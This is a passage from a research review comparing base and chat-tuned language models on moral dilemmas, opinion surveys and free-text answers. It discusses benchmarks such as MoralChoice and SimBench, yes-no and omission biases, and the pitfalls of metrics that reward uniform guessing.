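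In the ambiguous scenarios, most models split fairly evenly between the actions. The seven exceptions were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, two Claude models, and Google's PaLM 2 and Flan-T5-XL. Their answers had an average entropy of 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of about 80/20. GPT-4, the two Claude models and PaLM 2 also tended to choose the same actions. For instance, all four refused to help the mother die. The correlation between any two of these four was at least 0.75, while none correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group of mostly open-source models.

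### Uncertain within a wording, or inconsistent across wordings

To find out why a model looked undecided, Scherrer and colleagues split the entropy of its answers across question wordings into two parts and scored each separately. QF-E is the entropy within each wording, averaged over all wordings. QF-C is 1 minus the disagreement between wordings, so a perfectly consistent model scores 1.

Suppose a model chooses to help the mother 90 per cent of the time under three wordings and 10 per cent of the time under the other three. Averaged over all six, its choices are split 50/50, which gives a full bit of entropy. But its QF-E is only 0.47, because it strongly favours one answer under each wording, and its QF-C is also 0.47, below the 0.6 that the researchers require for consistency. A model that is split 50/50 under every wording has the same full bit of entropy, but scores 1 on both measures.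 The averaged entropy therefore doesn't distinguish a model that is undecided in the ordinary sense from one whose choice depends on the wording.

GPT-4, the two Claude models and PaLM 2 were certain and consistent on the ambiguous scenarios. Many open-source models were consistent but uncertain. Scherrer and colleagues hypothesised that training on human preferences had given the first group a general "preference" that carried over to ambiguous cases, whereas the open-source models had learned only to follow instructions on academic tasks.

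MoralChoice cannot test this hypothesis, because all 28 models had been fine-tuned for instructions or dialogue. The survey therefore compares two sorts of fine-tuned model, which also differ in size, maker and pretraining data. Google had not disclosed whether PaLM 2 received preference training. Flan-T5-XL is a partial counterexample, since it became decisive after tuning on academic tasks alone.

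### Base and chat models on the same scenarios

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) supplies the missing comparison between base and chat models. The paper tests a method for making models represent more viewpoints, and its baselines include results for unmodified base and chat models on MoralChoice. The metric is the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's token probabilities for the two actions and a target distribution. The target is 100 per cent for the commonsense action in clear scenarios and an even split in ambiguous ones.

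The table gives the results for three pairs of models. It also converts each distance into the split that would produce it if the model had the same split on every scenario. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, which limit the distance from an even split to 0.46. The published scores come very close to that limit without passing it.

| Model | Ambiguous: distance from 50/50 | Equivalent split | Clear: distance from commonsense | Equivalent probability of commonsense action |
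|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 0.09 | 63/37 | 0.36 | 67% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.29 | 87/13 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.14 | 69/31 | 0.22 | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B chat | 0.39 | 96/4 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-7B base | 0.15 | 71/29 | 0.18 | 91% |
| Gemma-7B chat | 0.46 | over 99/1 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |

The Llama 3 and Gemma base models were too unsure in the clear scenarios, where people agree. Their chat versions were almost perfect there, but they also gave one action nearly all the probability in the ambiguous scenarios. *Modular Pluralism* reports a stronger version of the same pattern for the two OpenAI models it treats as ChatGPT and its base, although its researchers were not certain that the two are related. The Llama 3 and Gemma base models were still more decisive in clear scenarios than in ambiguous ones, so their uncertainty was not just noise.

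Llama 2 is the exception, because its chat version did worse than its base version on both kinds of scenario, and worse than chance on the clear ones. This may have little to do with morals, since MoralChoice stores the commonsense action first. If the prompts kept that order, a tendency to choose the second option would produce this result.

Whether the chat models were too sure on the 680 ambiguous scenarios depends on the target. The even split used as the target is an assumption, since nobody polled people on these scenarios to set it. If 90 per cent of people would refuse to help the mother die, a model at 90/10 would match them better than one at 50/50. The comparison shows that chat training made the answers more extreme, but it is weaker evidence that they moved away from human opinion.

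Some of the narrowing also depends on the prompt. Telling the chat models to reflect diverse values and perspectives moved Llama 3 from the equivalent of 96/4 to 87/13 on ambiguous scenarios, and lowered its probability for the commonsense action only to about 99 per cent. The same instruction barely affected Gemma.

### Four studies of advice, and a model without the bias

Scherrer and colleagues averaged out the effect of question wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied that effect directly in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four chat models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems, such as whether to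 save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the dilemmas, they showed a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

The models also tended to answer no, however the question was worded. Both biases persisted in the second study, which used 474 new participants and reworded but logically equivalent dilemmas, and in the third, which used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the Reddit questions ("for doing X" versus "if I don't do X") produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between yes and no in people, and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

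Only the fourth study bears on training. In it, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat model showed strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not. Centaur was also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone is not enough to cause the biases. Maier told Dolan that the cause was training the model on what "the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot".

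The evidence for this cause is limited, though, because the comparison covers one family of models and, like most comparisons of released models, can't separate the effects of preference optimisation from those of the supervised stage before it. Researchers have since compared SFT and DPO versions of a model on trolley dilemmas.

The yes-no bias can also make a chat model's moral verdicts look narrower than they are. Suppose a model answers no 90 per cent of the time to both "Do you leave the meeting to help your roommate?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?". Each distribution of answers has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so either question alone makes the model look decisive. But the model helps the roommate 10 per cent of the time in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, an average of 50 per cent. A researcher who asked only the first question, and found the base model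 evenly split, would wrongly conclude that chat training had narrowed the model's moral verdict, when it had narrowed only the choice between yes and no.

### What the yes-no bias is made of

Reversing a question can show that something is wrong with a model's answers, but not what. A model may favour "yes" because of the word itself, the verdict it expresses, or its position in the list of options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences with 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, some taken from Cheung and colleagues. Huang tested ten released models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most with several reasoning settings.

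The basic measurement takes two versions of a question that differ in one feature. Call the model's probability of endorsing a given course of action $p_+$ when that feature favours the course, and $p_-$ when it favours the alternative. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ is the model's underlying stance and $b$ is the pull of the feature, both ranging from −1 to 1. In the roommate example, "yes" means helping in the first question and not helping in the second, so $p_+ = 0.10$ and $p_- = 0.90$. The stance is therefore zero and the pull is −0.80, strongly towards "no".

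Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and printed "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half. This divides the total pull towards an answer exactly into a part due to the answer's position and a part due to the word itself. A third comparison replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which letter stood for which verdict. Any remaining pull towards the affirmative verdict cannot come from the word "yes". Huang calls this remaining pull verdict attachment.

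The models had quite different biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest total pull, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the last option on the page. Its verdict attachment was close to zero, so it had no general tendency to reject things. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a total pull of just −0.08, so it would have passed a test that only reversed the question, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. In an ordinary yes/no question, a pull away from the word "yes" could cancel this out.

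Reasoning before answering reduced the bias somewhat. Sonnet 4.5's total pull moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest setting tested, which is still a sizeable bias.

Huang tested no base models and no Llama models, so these results don't contradict the finding that Llama 3.1's chat version had biases its base version lacked. But "yes-no bias" now seems to cover several separate effects, and the Llama comparison doesn't show which of them chat training introduced. If it introduced a preference for the word "no", training changed how the model answers forced-choice questions and perhaps left its moral stance unchanged. The omission bias is harder to dismiss this way because it concerns which course of action the model recommends.

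### Newer models, without a base model to compare

Later studies of released chat models generally find more decisive judgments than Scherrer and colleagues did in 2023. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* presented 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios to 22 instruction-tuned models, 60 times each. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule was below 50 per cent. For most developers, newer releases were more likely than older ones to follow the rule, and their median probability of breaking it was often below 25 per cent.

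In *Beyond Sycophancy*, eight chat models answered 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale. Within a single call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most likely answer an average probability of 0.98, compared with about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 chose an end of the scale on 63 per cent of dilemmas. A model's age is only a rough guide to how sharply it favours one answer, because GPT-4o, released in 2024, was also among the sharpest. Size may matter too, since the decisive models in MoralChoice tended to be the largest in their families.

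A model can answer consistently on one test and inconsistently on another, and two models can differ on the same question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that GPT-4o, asked 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time. Both models had been through chat training, so chat training alone can't explain the difference.

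None of these studies includes a base model. Newer models have had more preference training, but they also tend to have more pretraining data and more reinforcement learning on reasoning, and they are better at following an instruction to choose one option. Some may also have been trained on MoralChoice, which has been public since 2023. The claim that preference training made the verdicts sharper is therefore still a conjecture, as it was for Scherrer and colleagues.

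### Confident answers that change with the question

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four chat models on conflicts from Reddit. The models flipped their verdicts after an edit to the text more often when those verdicts already varied from run to run. The correlation between the entropy of verdicts over 14 runs and the flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. As normalised entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the predicted chance of a flip rose from 15–25 per cent to 35–55 per cent.

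A model with low entropy was not necessarily stable, however. Retelling a conflict from a different point of view, without changing what happened, altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts across the four models. Entropy did not predict the effects of changing the task's format. GPT-4.1 had the lowest entropy of the four and almost always repeated its own verdict. Yet moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message (the part of a prompt that sets up the model's task) changed 39 per cent of its verdicts, more than for any other model. DeepSeek V3, with the highest entropy, changed 19 per cent. These figures come from only 100 conflicts per model, but the gap is large.

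A model can have good reason to change its verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* added morally relevant details to its scenarios, such as making the person in danger a family member. This typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and the size of the shift did not depend on how firmly a model had kept to the rule before. The 132 people in a companion survey also shifted, most of all when the person in danger was close to them. Ignoring such details would be worse than changing the verdict, but moving an instruction from one message to another gives no reason to blame a different person.

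Huang offers an account of how a model can be confident and unstable at once. In the flipped pairs, the probability of endorsing a course follows

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance as measured by separate ratings, $m$ is how far a feature of the question pushes it, and $s$ is how gradually its answers move from one verdict to the other. A small $s$ means a decisive model. Across the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

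If a model has no stance on a dilemma ($\theta = 0$) and the push is a modest $m = 0.1$, the two versions of the question give 55 and 45 per cent at $s = 0.5$, but 97 and 3 per cent at $s = 0.03$. The more decisive model, with the lower $s$, reverses its verdict almost completely. If the model has a firm stance of $\theta = 0.8$, both versions give nearly the same answer at $s = 0.03$, and even at $s = 0.2$ they differ by only about 2 percentage points. The format of the question therefore matters most on dilemmas where the model is closest to undecided, which are also the ones where a loss of moral uncertainty would matter. If chat training lowers $s$, it could turn a slight sensitivity to wording into confident and contradictory verdicts.

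Forced choice can still recover a model's leaning if researchers vary the question systematically. Huang's stance estimates from balanced yes/no questions agreed well with a separate test in which models stated a decision in their own words and other models recorded it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87 for the typical model, and the models committed to one course of action in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 free-text responses. Because the prompt asked for a decision, the test does not show how often the models would give one to someone who simply asked for advice.

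## Opinion surveys with human answers as the yardstick

The comparison of base and chat models on the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas assumed an even split as the target, whereas opinion surveys record how people actually answered. Researchers can ask a model a multiple-choice survey question and compare the probability it gives each answer with the share of people who chose it. In most such comparisons, base models match the public more closely than chat models do, although this may be partly because base models have no opinion at all.

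### US polls and global surveys

The claim goes back to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from 15 of Pew Research's American Trends Panel polls, covering topics from abortion to automation. They classed four of the models as base models and five as tuned on human feedback. They measured the probability each model gave each answer letter, leaving out refusals.

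Many survey answers lie on a scale, and the measure accounts for how far apart they are. It calculates the least movement needed to turn the model's distribution into the public's, multiplying each amount of probability moved by the number of steps it moves. It then divides this total by the largest possible total and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The Jensen-Shannon distance would be 1 for both models.

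OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 for agreement with self-described moderates, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. The tuned model also scored lower for every other political group, with the largest drop for the very conservative (0.772 to 0.661) and the smallest for liberals (0.774 to 0.721). Most of the nine models agreed with the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

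Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option more than 99 per cent of the probability. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether its answers were simply wrong about opinion or reflected a group's most common opinion without the dissent. They sharpened each political group's answers until the most popular one dominated, then compared the model's answers with the sharpened ones. The model's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of about 99 per cent, which no real group of Democrats would.

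AI21's tuned model did not follow the pattern. It scored 0.804 against moderates, and its apparent base scored 0.810. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that the apparent base may itself have been instruction-tuned, in which case comparing the two models reveals little about the effect of training.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method beyond the United States with Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. On questions where people's answers were spread out, their models put most of the probability on a few options. They mainly studied chat models, so their result shows that those models' answers were narrow but not whether training made them so.

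### Base and chat models against the same people

Sorensen and colleagues compared base and tuned models on 741 of these global questions, all of which both Americans and Japanese had answered. One asks whether divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. They also used a personality test of 120 statements such as "Make friends easily", with answers from people around the world. Base models don't reliably answer with a letter, so the researchers put worked examples before each question. They averaged the results over five prompts with randomly chosen example answers.

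The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from people's answers, where smaller means closer, and the average entropy on the global questions. The entropy of the American answers was 0.99.

| Model | Distance from US answers | Distance on personality test | Entropy on global questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA base | 0.38 | 0.22 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca (tuned LLaMA) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| Tulu (tuned LLaMA) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
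| LLaMA2-7B base | 0.43 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| LLaMA2-7B chat | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA2-13B base | 0.37 | 0.42 | 1.19 |
| LLaMA2-13B chat | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 base (davinci-002) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

With one exception, every tuned model was further from the American answers than its base, and the Japanese answers gave the same ordering. The exception is the GPT-3 pair on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The base model's answers were unusually narrow there, with an entropy of 0.82 compared with 1.23 for people, and the tuned model's were slightly wider at 0.90. The exception is also hard to interpret because the relation between the two OpenAI models is uncertain.

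Alpaca and Tulu had supervised instruction tuning but no preference optimisation. Tulu still moved 0.14 further from the American answers, about as much as the two LLaMA2 chat models, which had RLHF. Preference training is therefore not the only thing that can narrow a model's survey answers.

The base models also spread their answers more widely than people did, so a little narrowing should have brought them closer to human answers. Alpaca's answers were still more spread out than the American public's, yet they had already moved further from the public's, so some of the probability must have gone to the wrong answers. The other tuned models narrowed too far, and the entropy of their answers fell well below the human level.

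### What a uniform guesser scores

A model that spreads its probability widely can come close to human opinion just by guessing. Suppose 52 per cent of people think a certain white lie is acceptable and 48 per cent think it is wrong. A model with no information about lying that gives each answer 50 per cent matches them almost perfectly. The next table uses the Jensen-Shannon distance again to compare this model with two confident models, on that question and on one where people split 95/5.

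| Model's answers | People split 52/48 | People split 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50, a uniform guess | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 97/3 for the majority view | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 97/3 for the minority view | 0.50 | 0.87 |

On the divisive question, a confident model is about equally far from the public whichever side it takes, and the uniform guess is closer. On the question with broad agreement, the uniform guess does badly, and the confident model's distance depends heavily on which side it takes. So if a survey consists largely of divisive questions, a low distance from the public could mean that a model has learned public opinion, or that it has learned nothing and is guessing uniformly.

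Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) present evidence in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that base models are often in the second position. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. With the options in their usual order, the entropy of a model's answers depended much more on the model than on the question. All the models tended to choose the option labelled A, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

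The researchers then asked each question under every possible ordering of the options, or a large sample of orderings, and averaged the results. The base models' averaged answers were almost exactly uniform, regardless of model size or question. They were split nearly evenly on the question about sex, as Americans' answers are, but also on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no.

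A model that always favours the same letter, or always picks the first option, comes out at an even split when its answers are averaged over both option orders. Suppose a model gives option A 90 per cent whatever the option is, and the public is split 52/48. The model is 0.37 away from the public in the pollster's order but only 0.02 away when averaged over both orders, although it has no view on the question in either case.

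This also offers a simpler explanation for why the models resemble some groups more than others. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people who were moderate, low-income, and Protestant or Catholic, and suggested that such people may have written much of the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are closest to uniform. When they repeated their analysis on the American and global opinion surveys, a group's apparent similarity to a model again rose with the entropy of its answers.

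The objection has limits. Census questions are about facts of the respondent's life, and there is little reason for a base model to lean either way on sex or income when it has no information about the respondent. Opinion questions are different because the training text contains people arguing about them. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results held when they changed the order of the options. And the objection applies much more to base models than to tuned ones, whose averaged answers varied considerably from question to question. But the tuned models were no closer to the census overall, and GPT-4, the best of them, was closer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

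*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* partly tests whether the base models were only guessing. The researchers randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the answers to a question, which keeps the entropy the same and would not affect a model that gave every answer equal probability. The distance from the American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.51 for LLaMA2-13B and from 0.38 to 0.45 for the original LLaMA, so these base models had put more probability on the answers people favour. For LLaMA2-13B chat, the distance rose as much as it did for LLaMA2-13B, from 0.53 to 0.67, so the chat model still favoured popular answers but put too much probability on them.

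However, the test doesn't rule out an effect of option order, because the five prompts used different example answers but kept the survey options in the same order. If people favour the earlier options in these surveys, a model biased towards the letter A would also pass.

The finding that chat models' answers are far more concentrated than the public's is fairly safe because it doesn't depend on the base models. The finding that base models are closer to the public is much weaker, and supporting it requires a score that gives no credit for guessing.

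### A benchmark that starts from the uniform guess

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built the guesser into their score. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion polls, personality tests and the dilemmas of the Moral Machine website, and tested 45 models. If $P$ is the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ the model's and $U$ the uniform one, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

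Total variation distance (TVD) is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a uniform guess.

By this standard, the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, and the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.2, barely better than guessing. The best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Large tuned models generally scored higher than their base versions, but smaller ones often scored lower.

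The researchers sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as entropy divided by its maximum. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, or a split of about 76/24 on a question with two options. The base models did better on more divisive questions.

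This is the most quoted form of the claim, and it would fit the theory well, because reward training sharpens small majorities. But the scoring formula means a base model could win on divisive questions without knowing anything about them. Hu and colleagues divide by a uniform guess's average distance from the human answers across the whole dataset, since dividing by its distance on a single question breaks down when people split evenly. A uniform guess therefore scores 0 on average but not on each question. The average distance over the benchmark's general-population questions is 0.335, so on the 52/48 question a uniform guess scores 94 and a 97/3 answer scores −34.

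How much this matters depends on the model. On the general-population questions, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B averaged a distance of 0.331 from people's answers, so it may have been close to guessing throughout. The base versions of OLMo-2-32B and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.271 and 0.268, so they must have had real information. The crossover probably reflects both effects, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

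Hu and colleagues also measured the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they used the probabilities of the answer letters, but they asked tuned models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option. That estimate is a prediction of other people's opinions and may not match how often the model itself would give each answer. A chat model that calls the white lie acceptable 97 times in 100 could still estimate that about half the public disagrees.

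The researchers made this choice because reading letter probabilities from the tuned models gave much worse scores, often far below zero. The gap between the two sets of scores may be the benchmark's most interesting result about what post-training removes. It suggests that tuned models still represent how people disagree, even though their direct answers no longer reflect it.

The same difference complicates the researchers' attempt to split the effect of tuning into parts. Using regression, they estimate that tuning improved scores by 4.72 points overall, with lower entropy worsening them by 1.74 points and everything else, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following, improving them by 6.46. But the 6.46 points also include any effect of switching from letter probabilities to stated percentages, because that switch coincided exactly with tuning.

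No single training stage accounts for all of the declines either. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the score fell from 13.8 for the base model to −20.5 after SFT, then rose to 9.4 after DPO. For the 7-billion version, it fell from 2.6 to −11.4 after SFT and to −19.6 after DPO.

### Predicting what each person did

In a larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used behavioural experiments instead of polls. They collected transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see real and invented compound words and press a key to say whether each exists. The researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models by the probability they gave to each person's actual response, using the same logarithmic loss as in pretraining.

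The base model predicted people's answers better in almost every comparison. The average gap, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. These effects are small but have grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

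A logarithmic penalty can also be much lower for a uniform guess than for an overconfident answer. If people split 52/48, a uniform guess has an average loss of 0.693, against 0.692 for a perfect forecast and 1.70 for a 97/3 answer. The post-trained models might have scored worse simply because they were too sure of the same favourite answers.

Binz and colleagues tested this by counting how often the models picked the answer that the person gave. Sharpening a distribution from 70/30 to 97/3 doesn't change which answer is most likely, so sharpening alone would not have made the post-trained models less accurate. They were less accurate, so post-training had changed which answers the models favoured. Uniform guessing could not have produced the base models' advantage, because it is right only as often as chance. Of the results that favour base models, this one is the least vulnerable to the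 guessing objection.

This evidence bears only indirectly on morals. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the gap was 0.18 in psycholinguistics (experiments on how people process language), 0.12 in reasoning and only 0.06 in economic games, which are probably the closest of the three to moral choice. The gap in reasoning may even be deliberate, since developers train models to avoid the mistakes people make.

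Extra training does not always cause this loss. Centaur, a Llama model that Binz and other colleagues had earlier fine-tuned on psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks it had not been trained on. It also beat its base model on SimBench, scoring 8.5 against 1.2. The aim of the extra training evidently matters more than whether a model has had any.

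### Real dilemmas as agreement falls

For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 moral dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", with 51,776 human verdicts. One poster asks whether it is acceptable not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Chat models have probably seen the forum in training and tend to side with whoever tells the story, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post neutrally and discarded every retelling that the model still recognised as forum material.

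They asked ten chat models for a verdict and a reason, once for each human verdict on the dilemma, and compared the shares that judged the behaviour acceptable. They avoided lettered options. Multiple-choice tests of values, they argue, constrain moral reasoning and often lead to inconsistent answers, and among the work they cite for this is a 2024 paper by Moore, Deshpande and Yang, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*

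The GPT models were the closest to people, with an average gap of 25 percentage points, followed by the Claude models at 28. Pooling the verdicts of all the models reduced the gap to 22. Agreement was good where at least 90 per cent of people gave the same verdict, but it worsened steadily as people became more divided. Where they split almost evenly, the gap reached about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pool.

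The guessing objection works in the opposite direction here. On a dilemma that divides people 52/48, a coin toss would be off by 2 points in the long run. If people split exactly evenly, a model that gave one verdict 84 per cent of the time would be off by 34 points. So the chat models were much worse than guessing on the hard dilemmas and much better on the easy ones, the same pattern as the 97/3 model in the earlier table. Russo and colleagues tested no base models, so they cannot show that post-training produced this pattern.

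The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's ten most frequent made up 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists.

### Whether a prompt can bring the spread back

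A suitable prompt might recover how human opinion divides if a chat model retains that information, but asking models to answer as members of a group has worked poorly. Santurkar and colleagues described one of 22 demographic groups to each model before asking about 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the gaps between well and badly represented groups remained. On SimBench questions chosen because groups differ on them, five leading models scored 1 to 5 points lower when asked to answer for a specific group than for the general population. The drop was largest, at about 10 points, for groups defined by how religious they are.

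Models did no better at predicting individuals. Binz and colleagues gave them each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, questionnaire answers, which changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This was also true of base models, so post-training can't be the cause.

Giving the models specific values to consider worked much better. Russo and colleagues counted how often people appealed to each value on a given topic, then drew a new small set of values for every call and asked the model to judge the dilemma based on them. One call might stress honesty and justice, the next harmony and compassion. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas not used to build the list of values. The models could reach either verdict when the prompt supplied the reasons. But the variety came from the human data behind the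 prompts, so a person who asks an ordinary chat model once still gets a single verdict.

For that person, the researchers tried merging several sets of values into one reply, which brings the reply closer to Overton pluralism. They showed 100 people pairs of replies, one merged and one ordinary. The participants rated the merged replies as more pluralistic and about equally clear and useful, and preferred them in 51.6 per cent of comparisons.

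## Free-text answers: from varied stances to balanced summaries

People who ask a chatbot about a moral problem rarely give it a list of options, so it can summarize several views instead of choosing one. Opinion surveys and forced-choice dilemmas don't allow that reply. When researchers let models write freely, base models tend to take a side and chat models tend to describe both, even on the kind of question where a chat model seems decided in a multiple-choice test.

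### Decided in one test, neutral in another

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) made nine chat models choose between two positions on contentious American issues, such as drone strikes and school uniforms. They took 107 issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website and used another model to reword each one neutrally. They asked a model about each issue 90 times, using six wordings 15 times each. They tested five models on every issue and the other four only on the ten that most divided the first five. In 38.6 per cent of the 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95 per cent of the answers took the same side. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, strongly favoured the US military's drone strikes.

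In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the chat version of the same model freely complete sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...". On political prompts, it produced balanced text that took no side. Many earlier studies had found chat models left-leaning, and Tam attributes the difference to the format of the questions. A model that can only agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" has to take a side, and its answers may happen to match what the questionnaire counts as progressive. Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024 paper by Röttger and colleagues that had already found that models' stated opinions depend heavily on whether a question is multiple-choice or open.

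The same distribution of verdicts can look neutral in free text and one-sided in a forced choice. Suppose a chat model answers the white-lie question with a balanced summary 94 per cent of the time, with yes 5.8 per cent of the time and with no 0.2 per cent of the time. If a forced choice removes the summary and keeps the ratio of yes to no the same, the model answers yes 97 per cent of the time.

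Tests that add a middle option give mixed results. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added compromises and reframed options to two-way dilemmas, which substantially changed what 15 models chose, and many favoured the compromise. Choosing a compromise is different from being undecided, though. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with a coin flip as one of the options. Models chose the coin flip much less often than people did.

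Refusals are also poor evidence of doubt. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position in 83.3 per cent of its answers on gun control and 74.4 per cent on reparations for slavery, while the other models in *MILLSTONE* almost never refused. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even equal numbers for each side. If Opus 4 had refused because it found the two sides evenly matched, balanced arguments should not have changed its response. More likely, the model had learned not to volunteer political opinions, and Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained it not to.

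Models' forced-choice verdicts can also be easy to change. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative opinion of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, every time the prompt contained only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut the share of negative opinions to 6.7 per cent.

### Several base-model answers in one response

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that chat training loses little of value in free text, because the chat model combines several of the base model's answers into one. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on controversial topics that could be answered yes or no, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions from online forums, such as who was the greatest woman in history. They drew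 five answers to each question.

The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's. On ConflictingQA, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means that both use exactly the same words. The chat answers were eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, against 2.21 for the base model.

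To see whether the chat model had dropped anything worth keeping, the researchers compared each chat answer with five base answers. They calculated the share of words each pair had in common. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of each base answer and, from 1 to 5, how fully the chat answer covered its information. On LIMA-OE, the base answers with the most content missing from the chat answer tended to be poor, and one was a fragment of computer data. Helpful base answers mostly contained information that the chat answer already included.

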